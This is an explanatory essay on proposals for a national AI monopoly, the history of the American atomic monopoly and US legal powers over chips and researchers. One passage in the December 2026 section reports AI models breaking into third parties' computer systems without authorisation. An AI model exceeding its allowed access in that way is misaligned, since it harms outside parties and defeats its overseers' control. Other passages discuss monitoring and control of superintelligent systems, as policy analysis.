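# Could one country monopolise advanced AI, and how would its rivals respond?

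## What would a national monopoly over advanced AI be, and why do some people want one?

A country would have a national monopoly over advanced AI if it alone controlled the most capable systems and could keep every other country from matching them. No country is in that position. Competing private companies build the leading American systems, and Chinese companies compete with them. Since 2024, however, several writers in the United States and an advisory commission of the US Congress have argued for a single secure project, directed by the government, that would gather the country's leading AI researchers and chips to build machines far more capable than people before China does.

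Writers usually compare an attempt at an AI monopoly to the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort that produced the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) disputes the comparison in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, arguing that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Because of this comparison, nearly all of this literature is about an American programme and a Chinese rival. Nothing in the reasoning requires those roles, and most of the arguments are just as strong or weak if China seeks the monopoly.

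### Ahead, alone, or able to shut others out

Talk of "winning the AI race" conflates three conditions, though a country can meet some without meeting all of them. A country is ahead if its best system beats everyone else's. It is alone if nobody else has a system in the same class. It can shut others out if it can stop them from building one, whether through control of the chip supply, secrecy, sabotage, threats or a treaty. A national monopoly requires all three, and the ability to shut others out is the hardest to get.

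Suppose one state reaches some level of AI in March and its rival reaches it in September. The six-month lead is only a head start if the leader spends it selling software, but it may become a monopoly if the leader uses it to disable the rival's data centres or press the rival into an inspection agreement. Evidence that a country leads is therefore little help in judging whether it could monopolise advanced AI.

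The definition also requires that a *state* be in control, and a country does not automatically meet that condition when its companies lead the field. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study from the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that the Chinese Communist Party might at any given moment know more than the US government about the newest work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because Chinese agencies may and do spy on American companies, while American agencies may not. On this account, American firms could be far ahead without the US government controlling the technology.

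### What there is to monopolise

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called model weights. Training consists of running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until its outputs are good. This takes computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling. The secure site that Harris and Harris have in mind would draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

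A trained model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs chips to run it, and the supply of chips determines how many copies can run at once and how fast. A country seeking a monopoly must therefore protect the file from theft and also protect its computing hardware, which is too large to carry off, from sabotage.

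Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them. Definitions vary slightly (Harris and Harris require systems significantly more capable than humans at *all* tasks), but authors agree that the step from AGI to superintelligence might be short because AI research is itself a cognitive task. Once AI systems can do it without human researchers, each generation can design the next, a process known as intelligence recursion.

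A small lead looks so valuable because AI systems could speed up AI research itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who did most to popularise the idea of a state programme, imagines a hundred million AI systems making a decade's progress in a year. At that rate, a six-month lead is equivalent to five years of progress at the old pace. A rival left to itself would enter the same fast phase six months later, so the lead would still be only six months long. During that time, the leader could do something that the rival cannot undo.

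A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for one state to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. According to a summary of Aschenbrenner's argument that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) posted for a seminar, superintelligence would confer a "decisive economic and military advantage", and the survival of the free world is at stake. He expects the whole American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and he worries about superhuman hacking and stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent before it could respond. Harris and Harris call the advantage decisive and possibly permanent. These claims are extrapolations, since nobody has observed a superintelligence in a war, but the case for a monopoly depends more on the premise that superintelligence would be decisive than on any other.

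### From "The Project" to a plan

People inside the AI companies were discussing a government takeover before anyone proposed it in print. Harris and Harris recall that, while they were preparing their March 2024 report, a researcher took one of them aside on a tour of a laboratory and asked them to recommend nationalisation. The idea reached a wide public that June, when Aschenbrenner published a long series of essays. OpenAI had fired him a few months earlier, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security.

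*IV. The Project*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, mainly forecasts that the US government will take charge of AI development whether or not anybody recommends it, just as it ignored Covid for weeks and then shut the country down and appropriated trillions of dollars. By 2026 or 2027, he wrote, frightening demonstrations of AI and the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories would have officials asking for an AGI Manhattan Project. Sometime between late 2026 and 2028, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed, and superintelligence would follow by 2030.

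He would accept an arrangement short of literal nationalisation. The companies might "voluntarily" merge into a joint venture with the cloud providers and the government, on terms like those between the Pentagon and Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He also wants an inner circle of allies (Britain for Google's DeepMind laboratory, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, NATO members for industry), modelled on the secret wartime pact by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their atomic work. Other countries, including non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use superintelligence offensively against them. His plan is closer to an American-led cartel with a nonproliferation treaty than to one state keeping a secret. He also has a financial interest in the field, having founded an investment firm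 focused on AGI by the time of the Stanford seminar.

Within months, the idea was taken up by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to advise it on the security side of relations with China. In its November 2024 annual report, the Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is in effect superintelligence. The measures it proposed were more modest than the name suggests: multi-year contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority for the project's supplies. The Commission can only advise, and its proposal dealt with reaching AGI first and included no plan for stopping anyone else.

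Such a plan appears in the Gladstone study of April 2025. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including intelligence officers, laboratory researchers, constitutional lawyers and former special forces soldiers who toured a working data centre with them. They leave open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them as contractors or keep them at arm's length, but they are much clearer about the project's purpose. A key objective is to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", which the published version describes only in part because they redacted the rest. They want the project tied from the beginning to offensive counterintelligence that disrupts similar projects abroad, with any new AI capability that can give the United States more time quickly used in those operations.

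The three proposals borrow the same wartime name but have different aims. The Commission wanted the country to be ahead. Aschenbrenner wants a bloc to be ahead and then keep the rest of the world behind through bargaining or force. Harris and Harris want a lead and an active campaign to preserve it, and their proposal is the closest of the three to a national monopoly in the strict sense.

### The case for a programme

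Supporters give the most weight to security, which Aschenbrenner thinks might be a sufficient reason by itself. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and they report a running joke among the staff of one that it is "the leading Chinese AI lab". They also describe how an American company racing to build superintelligence might mainly help China. When the company gets noticeably close, Chinese intelligence copies what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work, and gives the stolen material to Chinese firms to finish.

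The public evidence they cite is narrower than their conclusion. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, a Chinese hacking group sent phishing messages to OpenAI employees, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened customers' cloud data. The claim that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models comes from unnamed insiders, so outsiders cannot check it. The insiders may well be right, since victims of espionage rarely publish the details.

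Even if Harris and Harris are right about spies, that is a reason to guard the laboratories, which is different from merging them. They concede this by offering recommendations that the government could carry out without a full national project. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks no private company could hold out if stealing the weights became the top priority of China's Ministry of State Security. He thinks protecting them would require help from the intelligence agencies, severe vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, offices sealed against eavesdropping, and physical protection of the data centres. An organisation operating under those rules would be close to a government project, even if it remained private in name.

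The simplest argument for a single national programme is that it would pool scientists and chips. Aschenbrenner wants the best scientists in one place and every available chip in use. If five companies have equal stocks of chips, each can train a model on a fifth of the total, while one programme could use the whole stock in a single training run. It would also make each expensive mistake once instead of five times. The drawback is that if the programme backs the wrong method, no competitor will be trying a different one.

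The safety argument also appeals to people who have no special interest in beating China. AI researchers do not know how to make sure that a system much more intelligent than its makers will do what they want, and finding out may take time. If a company stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result, its competitors gain three months on it, so each company has a reason to press on. A single national programme would have no domestic competitors, and if it led its foreign rival by a year, it could, in Aschenbrenner's phrase, "spend some of our lead" on making the next system safe. Harris and Harris also argue that a longer lead leaves more time to develop tools for controlling AI.

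The safety argument depends on the lead being real and surviving the project's announcement. Harris and Harris say that China would know about an American superintelligence cluster from the outset, and would respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American effort. If a government centralises to gain an extra year for safety work but provokes its rival into closing the gap, it will have central control but not the extra year. Harris and Harris also insist that until someone secures the laboratories "there is no lead for us to lose". If so, the United States currently has no lead to use for safety work, and the argument holds only once the laboratories are secure.

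Fear of the rival underlies all of this. Harris and Harris admit that a national project would be expensive, disruptive and politically fraught, but they think it would be far worse if the Chinese Communist Party got to superintelligence first. They see signs that Beijing is already moving, including a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, announced in January 2025. Press reports valued it at $137 billion, but they prefer a figure of about $275 billion, which adjusts for what the money buys inside China. They also cite reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made certain employees hand in their passports. This is good evidence that the Chinese government takes AI seriously and guards its secrets, but weaker evidence that it is making a bid for superintelligence. Harris and Harris themselves write that the investment "could be viewed" as a first move towards one.

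Both sides can also feel this fear. An official in Beijing who read a proposal for an American project equipped with denial capabilities, and intended to disrupt its competitors, could use every argument in this section to justify a Chinese project. The fear is the strongest reason for starting a programme, and it grows when the other side starts one. The theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction predicts that such fears would lead to sabotage or attack, but whether they would depends on rivals' choices.

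### Power at home

If the programme works, the AI does what its operators want, no spy has stolen it, and the rival is out of the race. A small group of officials would then command the most powerful technology in the world, and the obvious objection is that nobody would be left to stop them. Harris and Harris, who support the programme, give the fullest statement of this worry. They think that the checks on which American democracy depends "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a project which met all its other goals would still have failed if the people in charge used it against American ideals.

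Harris and Harris argue that rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to administer and workers to pay taxes. Any of these groups can refuse, and that possibility restrains even quite nasty governments. A ruler with a superintelligence deployed at scale could draw revenue from an automated economy and would need very few people's cooperation. Their first example is Xi Jinping, but they add that in their own country a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Secrecy makes the problem worse, because preventing leaks means limiting how many people take part in decisions.

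Situational Awareness gives the standard reply that the alternative is no better and probably worse. Aschenbrenner argues that somebody will command superintelligence, and that if the government does not, the chief executive of a company will. He finds it plausible that such a person could stage a coup against the US government. He adds that elected governments already control armies and nuclear weapons, and that constitutions, courts and "generals refusing to follow illegal orders" have long restrained them, whereas the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

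This is a reasonable answer to someone who would leave everything to a single company, but it does much less to address the worry about dependence. Generals can refuse illegal orders because armies consist of people, and the programme he recommends would automate much of those people's work. He makes this point about the companies in a footnote, where he writes that a chief executive planning a coup would not need the staff's cooperation because AI would by then have taken over most of their work. The same holds for a government project. He also expects two or three leading AI developers if the government stays out. Two or three companies competing under government oversight provide weak checks, but merging them would remove the competition and make the government part of the project it would otherwise oversee.

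Supporters therefore need a design, and some have started on one. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the programme's key officials, and he notes that Congress and even the vice president were kept in the dark about the Manhattan Project, which he would not repeat. He also hopes that allies with a share in the project would act as a check on its leader. Harris and Harris go into more detail:

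- Several people would have to approve any major decision independently, and the rules would settle in advance which decisions count as major.
- No team member could question an AI alone once its powers of persuasion passed a certain level.
- Overseers would speak directly and constantly to the technical researchers, who would have both legal protection and a duty to report problems. The authors complain that AI companies currently filter what officials hear through their policy teams.
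- Evidence of a serious breach, of a system too difficult to control, or of failing oversight would be grounds for halting development.
- An economic "offramp" would move the technology into ordinary commercial use, so that its benefits did not stay inside the fence.

Harris and Harris took some of this from nuclear command, and they acknowledge the limits of the comparison. The operator of a nuclear weapon has roughly two decisions to make, where to aim and whether to fire, and a system of codes and keys can govern both. The operator of a superintelligence can ask it for anything, and they leave the question of how to check such open-ended requests to the designers. Much of their chapter on the chain of command consists of similar questions. They say that nobody has experience of designing oversight for a project like this, that checks slow a programme down, and that they must be in place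 before anyone needs them. A government rushing to beat a rival is unlikely to take that kind of care.

Their one argument that oversight would help in the race is that other countries will have to choose sides, and will have less to fear from a superpower that submits its project to credible democratic control. The argument is attractive, but it depends on foreigners trusting checks that operate largely in secret.

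### How things stand in December 2026

No country is publicly known to have a state programme to build superintelligence. The US federal scheme that people most often mistake for one is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order invoked the Manhattan Project, but it set up a Department of Energy platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. The mission funds AI for science and leaves the leading AI companies competing to build the most capable general models.

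On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on "super intelligence" and, at a White House meeting with the heads of the industry, a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order is about vocabulary, although the day's events sounded like the beginning of a monopoly. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules and contracts are exempt, and the legal meaning is whatever US law already defines as AI. The president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Official American usage of "super intelligence" now covers quite ordinary software, so a federal document that contains the phrase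 is not evidence of a plan to build something beyond human ability.

The accord has more substance. Its signatories were Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should establish four layers of control. They should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, including any tendency to break into outside computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems they identify. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

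None of this is legally required. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord does not pool chips or move researchers, and every company keeps its own model weights. Supporters of centralisation could build only on the regular meetings, since companies that agree on standards might some day agree to slow down together. For now, the companies are competing for funding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) noted that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding that same day, while Anthropic was preparing the share sale it completed in November.

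The accord is also a partial test of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected shocks, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, to push Washington into taking over. Anthropic has since reported four similar cases, in which its models got into third parties' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own. His window for a government project runs to 2028, and he could say that these incidents were too mild to count. But Washington's first response has been a voluntary pact, and he thought self-regulation inadequate to the problem.

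Politicians and AI executives have meanwhile begun discussing government ownership of AI companies, for reasons that have little to do with China. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) described an odd convergence in June 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public take a 50 per cent stake in the large AI companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked to meet him and said he supported public equity, but not a stake that large. Trump, whose administration had already taken a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, said the idea "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as candidates, and that Anthropic was staying out of a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares.

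Sanders's bill followed within two weeks. *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, a sovereign wealth fund that Sanders values at nearly $7 trillion, and an independent commission to oversee it. The fund would pay for direct payments to Americans and for health care, education and housing. Its shares would give it a claim on profits and, if they carry votes, a say in choosing directors, but would not bring the companies' chips together in one place. Still, the fund would own half of every large AI company, and whoever cast its votes could press these competing firms in the same direction. The plan stops some way short of a state programme, but it is somewhat closer to one than the accord is.

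Some people also advocate outright nationalisation, some of them because of domestic concerns. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman demanded it because he does not want oligarchs in charge of what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction (*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*). Adam Thierer opposes such demands in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that each revolution in information technology brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs.

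Sanders has also joined Representative Greg Casar of Texas in proposing to ban superintelligence. They reject the premise, shared by Aschenbrenner, the Commission and the Harrises, that someone will build it and the United States should therefore build it first. Supporters of that view would answer that US law does not bind Chinese laboratories, so a rival could still build it. A ban that removed the danger everywhere would need China's agreement or some way to compel it.

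## How did the American monopoly on nuclear weapons end?

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 16 July 1945, when it exploded one in the New Mexico desert, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded one of nearly the same design. No other state programme has come so close to what Aschenbrenner and the Harrises have in mind. People in Washington discussed giving up the monopoly and protecting it by law or by war, but they never managed to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb.

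### What the spies took

Britain started the first concerted atomic bomb programme but could not spare the resources in wartime, so it sent its scientists to join the American Manhattan Project as junior partners. Canada and scores of refugee scientists from Europe also took part. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, later estimated that more than 600,000 people had worked on it at some point. Most knew little beyond their own jobs. Plants in Tennessee enriched uranium, reactors in Washington State made plutonium, and the designers worked at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, put the project's cost at around $30 billion in today's money.

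According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Groves also set up a trust that cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Groves kept this so secret that hardly anyone who later tried to predict when the Soviet Union would get a bomb knew about it.

The United States kept its bomb project secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union, which was then an ally. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* dates Moscow's first report of a possible Anglo-American bomb to September 1941, almost a year before the US Army set up its project. The historian John Earl Haynes told Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history archive, that the Soviets' best information came through Britain for a couple of years because Roosevelt and Churchill had partly merged the two programmes. The secrecy itself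 also alerted a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, who noticed that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to warn him.

Three spies, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another. Historians have since identified a fourth, Seborer, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Most of the project's spies volunteered, usually out of communist conviction. But Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* reports that some spied because they thought nuclear war was less likely if no nation had a monopoly on the bomb. A programme that seeks a monopoly may therefore give some of its staff a reason to leak.

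The historian David Holloway interviewed several of the Soviet bomb-makers, and *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) records his account of the information they received. A stolen British report showed that a bomb was feasible. They learned from Los Alamos that plutonium atoms split spontaneously, which complicates the design of a plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. Fuchs supplied a fairly detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet designers, under pressure to be quick, copied the bomb. The Soviets also got help from the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project that the US government published in August 1945. Groves supported its publication and thought it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed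 30,000 copies.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary. The Department of Energy puts it at at least 12 to 18 months. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Klaus Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) gave Holloway's estimate as "months or even years". If two years is right, the Soviet test would have come in the summer of 1951 without the spies, and the monopoly would have lasted six years instead of four.

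So espionage probably sped up the Soviet bomb but wasn't necessary for it. Before Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet physicists had already worked out that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of fissile material. They lacked uranium more than ideas. One of their biggest time savings came in 1945, when a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor.

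The American success probably mattered more than any document. In May 1945 the Soviet project was still small, and its leaders asked for only 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his government's highest priority. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

### Five years, always five years

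American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would get the bomb were mostly bad, and they got worse as the date approached. Gordin collected many of them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecasts. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records an early forecast by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
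|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | A lead of three or four years at most |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps six years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | Five years |
| CIA analysts | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| J. Robert Oppenheimer, former head of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
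| CIA analysts | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The last of these came out five days before the Soviet test. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

Gordin points out that the people with the most secret information tended to make the worst guesses. Groves knew about the attempt to corner the uranium supply and the huge industrial effort behind the bomb, and he thought a ruined country with poor ore could not repeat it. He was right that uranium and heavy industry would slow the Soviets down more than physics would. But he didn't account for Stalin's power to starve the civilian economy, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and send people across Central Asia to look for ore. The physicists' guesses were closer, partly by luck, because they were estimating how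 long it would take to do the one part of the work that terror could not speed up.

Groves had listened to the industrialists who built his plants. War on the Rocks reports that one of them, Rafferty of Union Carbide, thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gas-diffusion plant for enriching uranium. His estimate was more reasonable than it looks, because the Soviets got no highly enriched uranium until 1951, according to Holloway. But they had also pursued plutonium, so they did not have to wait for enriched uranium to build a bomb.

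The CIA's mistake is more troubling, because its analysts had the evidence. From December 1946, a chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was making very pure calcium, a metal used to extract uranium from ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. That was enough calcium to produce 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys over this evidence because the surveys indicated that the Soviet Union did not have the ore. They also assumed that Western export controls were working and that the Soviets would go no faster than the Americans had, although the Soviets knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

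The analysts had some good information that suggested the wrong conclusion. The official estimate reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* noted that in the summer of 1947 the highest Soviet authority was worried about the lack of progress. That fits Holloway's finding that Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947 and was badly behind. The 1949 test came two years after his original date, but it was still shockingly early to Washington.

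### The offer to Moscow and the law against London

A group of American officials and scientists, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, proposed in March 1946 that no country should have the bomb. Under their Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and every plant that could be used to make a weapon. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation instead of punishment. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could veto them.

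The Baruch Plan would have moved in stages, starting with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources and ending with the Americans handing over their bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which every country would ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months, and inspection would come later. The Baruch Plan won ten votes in the UN's atomic energy commission on 31 December 1946, but it failed because the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

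Better diplomacy would probably not have secured international control of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that there were too many obstacles. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets to American bombers. Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Many American officials wrongly expected the monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. Holloway was at first sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged the Allies to approach Stalin early, but his research led him to think that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway.

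Congress meanwhile tried to protect the secret with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act put the technology under government control and banned sharing atomic information with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Soviet intelligence already had the design, so the ban affected Britain most. Britain had restarted its own project after Hiroshima, and its government decided in January 1947 to make a bomb, which it tested in October 1952. The Act also kept private companies out of the industry until Congress revised it in 1954 to let them develop nuclear technology commercially (The National Interest, 2025).

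### Why nobody attacked in time

A country that is sure to lose its advantage has a reason to use it while it lasts. Several American generals made this argument, including Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz. So did the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known for his pacifism, who wanted the United States at least to threaten war. The military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic plants unless it accepted the Baruch Plan. Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American planners, though leaders tended to speak of it cryptically because striking first went against a strong national ideal.

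The means were poor. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, with problems in assembling and delivering them. The Soviet plants were scattered, and American planners did not know where to aim. They had no agents in the country. A raid would probably have started a general war, and after demobilisation the Americans could not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Europe, perhaps for a year or more. The public was tired of war. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956, so even people who might have favoured an attack saw no hurry. Support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb. (Washington would face a similar choice over China's programme in the 1960s.)

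Threatening the Soviet Union did not work much better. Stalin thought that if he gave way once, the Americans would keep intimidating him, so he was deliberately stubborn. James Byrnes, the US Secretary of State, at first expected the bomb to help him in negotiations, but changed his mind when it did not. After the monopoly ended, NSC 68, an official American report of April 1950, called for massive military spending. The National Security Archive describes the Soviet nuclear test as one of the things that prompted the report.

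### How far the analogy reaches

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It partly defends the practice, arguing that an old case can suggest policies even when the technologies differ a lot. But nuclear history is a single case, and it might have gone differently under another president or if a spy had been luckier.

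The bomb gave the Americans destructive power, but it did not help them find Soviet reactors, build more bombs or break into Soviet communications. Believers in a decisive strategic advantage expect superintelligence to help with all of these. If they are right, the failure of 13 bombs to stop Stalin is weak evidence of what an AI monopolist could do, though the 1940s are a better guide if superintelligence turns out to be less useful. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons gain little further strategic value once a country can be sure of retaliating, whereas AI has no obvious point of that kind. A country that matched its rival's AI from a year ago might therefore still be in danger from the rival's newer AI.

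Advanced chips are in some ways easier to monopolise than uranium. Groves's attempt to corner the uranium market failed because uranium is fairly common and the Soviets only had to look for it, while advanced chips have to be manufactured. But better methods can reduce the number of chips needed for a given level of AI, whereas physics sets the minimum amount of fissile material for a given bomb design. Chips also have millions of ordinary buyers, while uranium before the war was used mainly in yellow pigment, so taking it off the market upset few people.

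The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is who owns the technology. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, argues that governments have already missed the chance to monopolise AI's development, because the people, patents and money are in private companies. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, attributes the difference to political economy, and repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that wanted an AI monopoly now would have to take over or restrict access to a product that businesses use every day, which Roosevelt did not have to do.

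Companies also give the technology away. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Gibbons sees no nuclear counterpart to such a release, but she finds it useful to compare the head of an AI company with an American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the company head can decide almost alone whether to release a model that others might use to cause mass harm.

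The lessons about governments carry over best. Leaders who control a scarce input tend to overrate their control, and a Chinese government with the lead could as easily make the same mistake about American engineers that Groves made about Soviet ones. A demonstration of success can turn a rival's small research effort into a crash programme. Excluding an ally can produce another independent power, and a monopolist may hesitate to use its advantage until the advantage has gone. The four-year figure does not carry over, because it came from the time needed to find ore, build reactors and make plutonium. An AI rival might need far less time if it could steal a finished model, or far more if it could not make the chips.

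## Could a government gather the people and the chips?

When the Manhattan Project needed plutonium, nobody was selling it, so the army built its own reactors. The chips and researchers that a state AI programme would need today already exist, but companies own the chips and employ the researchers. The US government could probably get the chips, though this would badly hurt everyone else who uses them. It would find the researchers harder to get.

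### Orders, allocation and seizure

The law people usually have in mind is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III offers loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to companies that expand supply. Title VII is mostly definitions, but it also provides for voluntary agreements with industry. These agreements might suit the joint venture Aschenbrenner imagines, because they give participating companies a defence against antitrust suits.

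Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one lets the government buy the same product as everybody else but get it first, which Rozenshtein (2026) calls queue-jumping in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. This is routine in defence procurement, and the Manhattan Project had a similar right. The stronger power lets the president force a company to take a contract it doesn't want, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Truman's government used it to ration copper and aluminium, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it in the pandemic to redirect vaccines and test kits.

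Chips suit the allocation power because they are scarce physical goods, as copper was in the 1950s. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how a president might use the power to direct so much of the country's computing power to the programme that nobody outside it could train a leading model. The government would then have a monopoly at home without nationalising any companies. She adds that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

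The doubt is reasonable, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War and judges have said little about its limits. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that governments may do better to keep the power for an emergency. The president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that he can't get enough of it without badly disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably meet these conditions. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. But presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the bill would not be much of an obstacle to a determined one.

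The Act no longer lets the government seize a company. Title II of the original Act allowed it to requisition property, but Congress let that title lapse on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Truman had bypassed Title II in 1952, when he seized the steel mills to prevent a strike. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Act's procedure was too slow, but the Court ruled 6–3 that he had no power to seize the mills. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, seem to have missed the lapse, since they write that the government could use the Act to requisition power stations near an AI site. A president couldn't take a power station, but he could order the power company to supply the site first, which might have much the same effect.

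The president has even less power over researchers, because the Act exempts employment contracts from the orders he may give. He could order OpenAI to deliver computing time, but not force its engineers to come to work.

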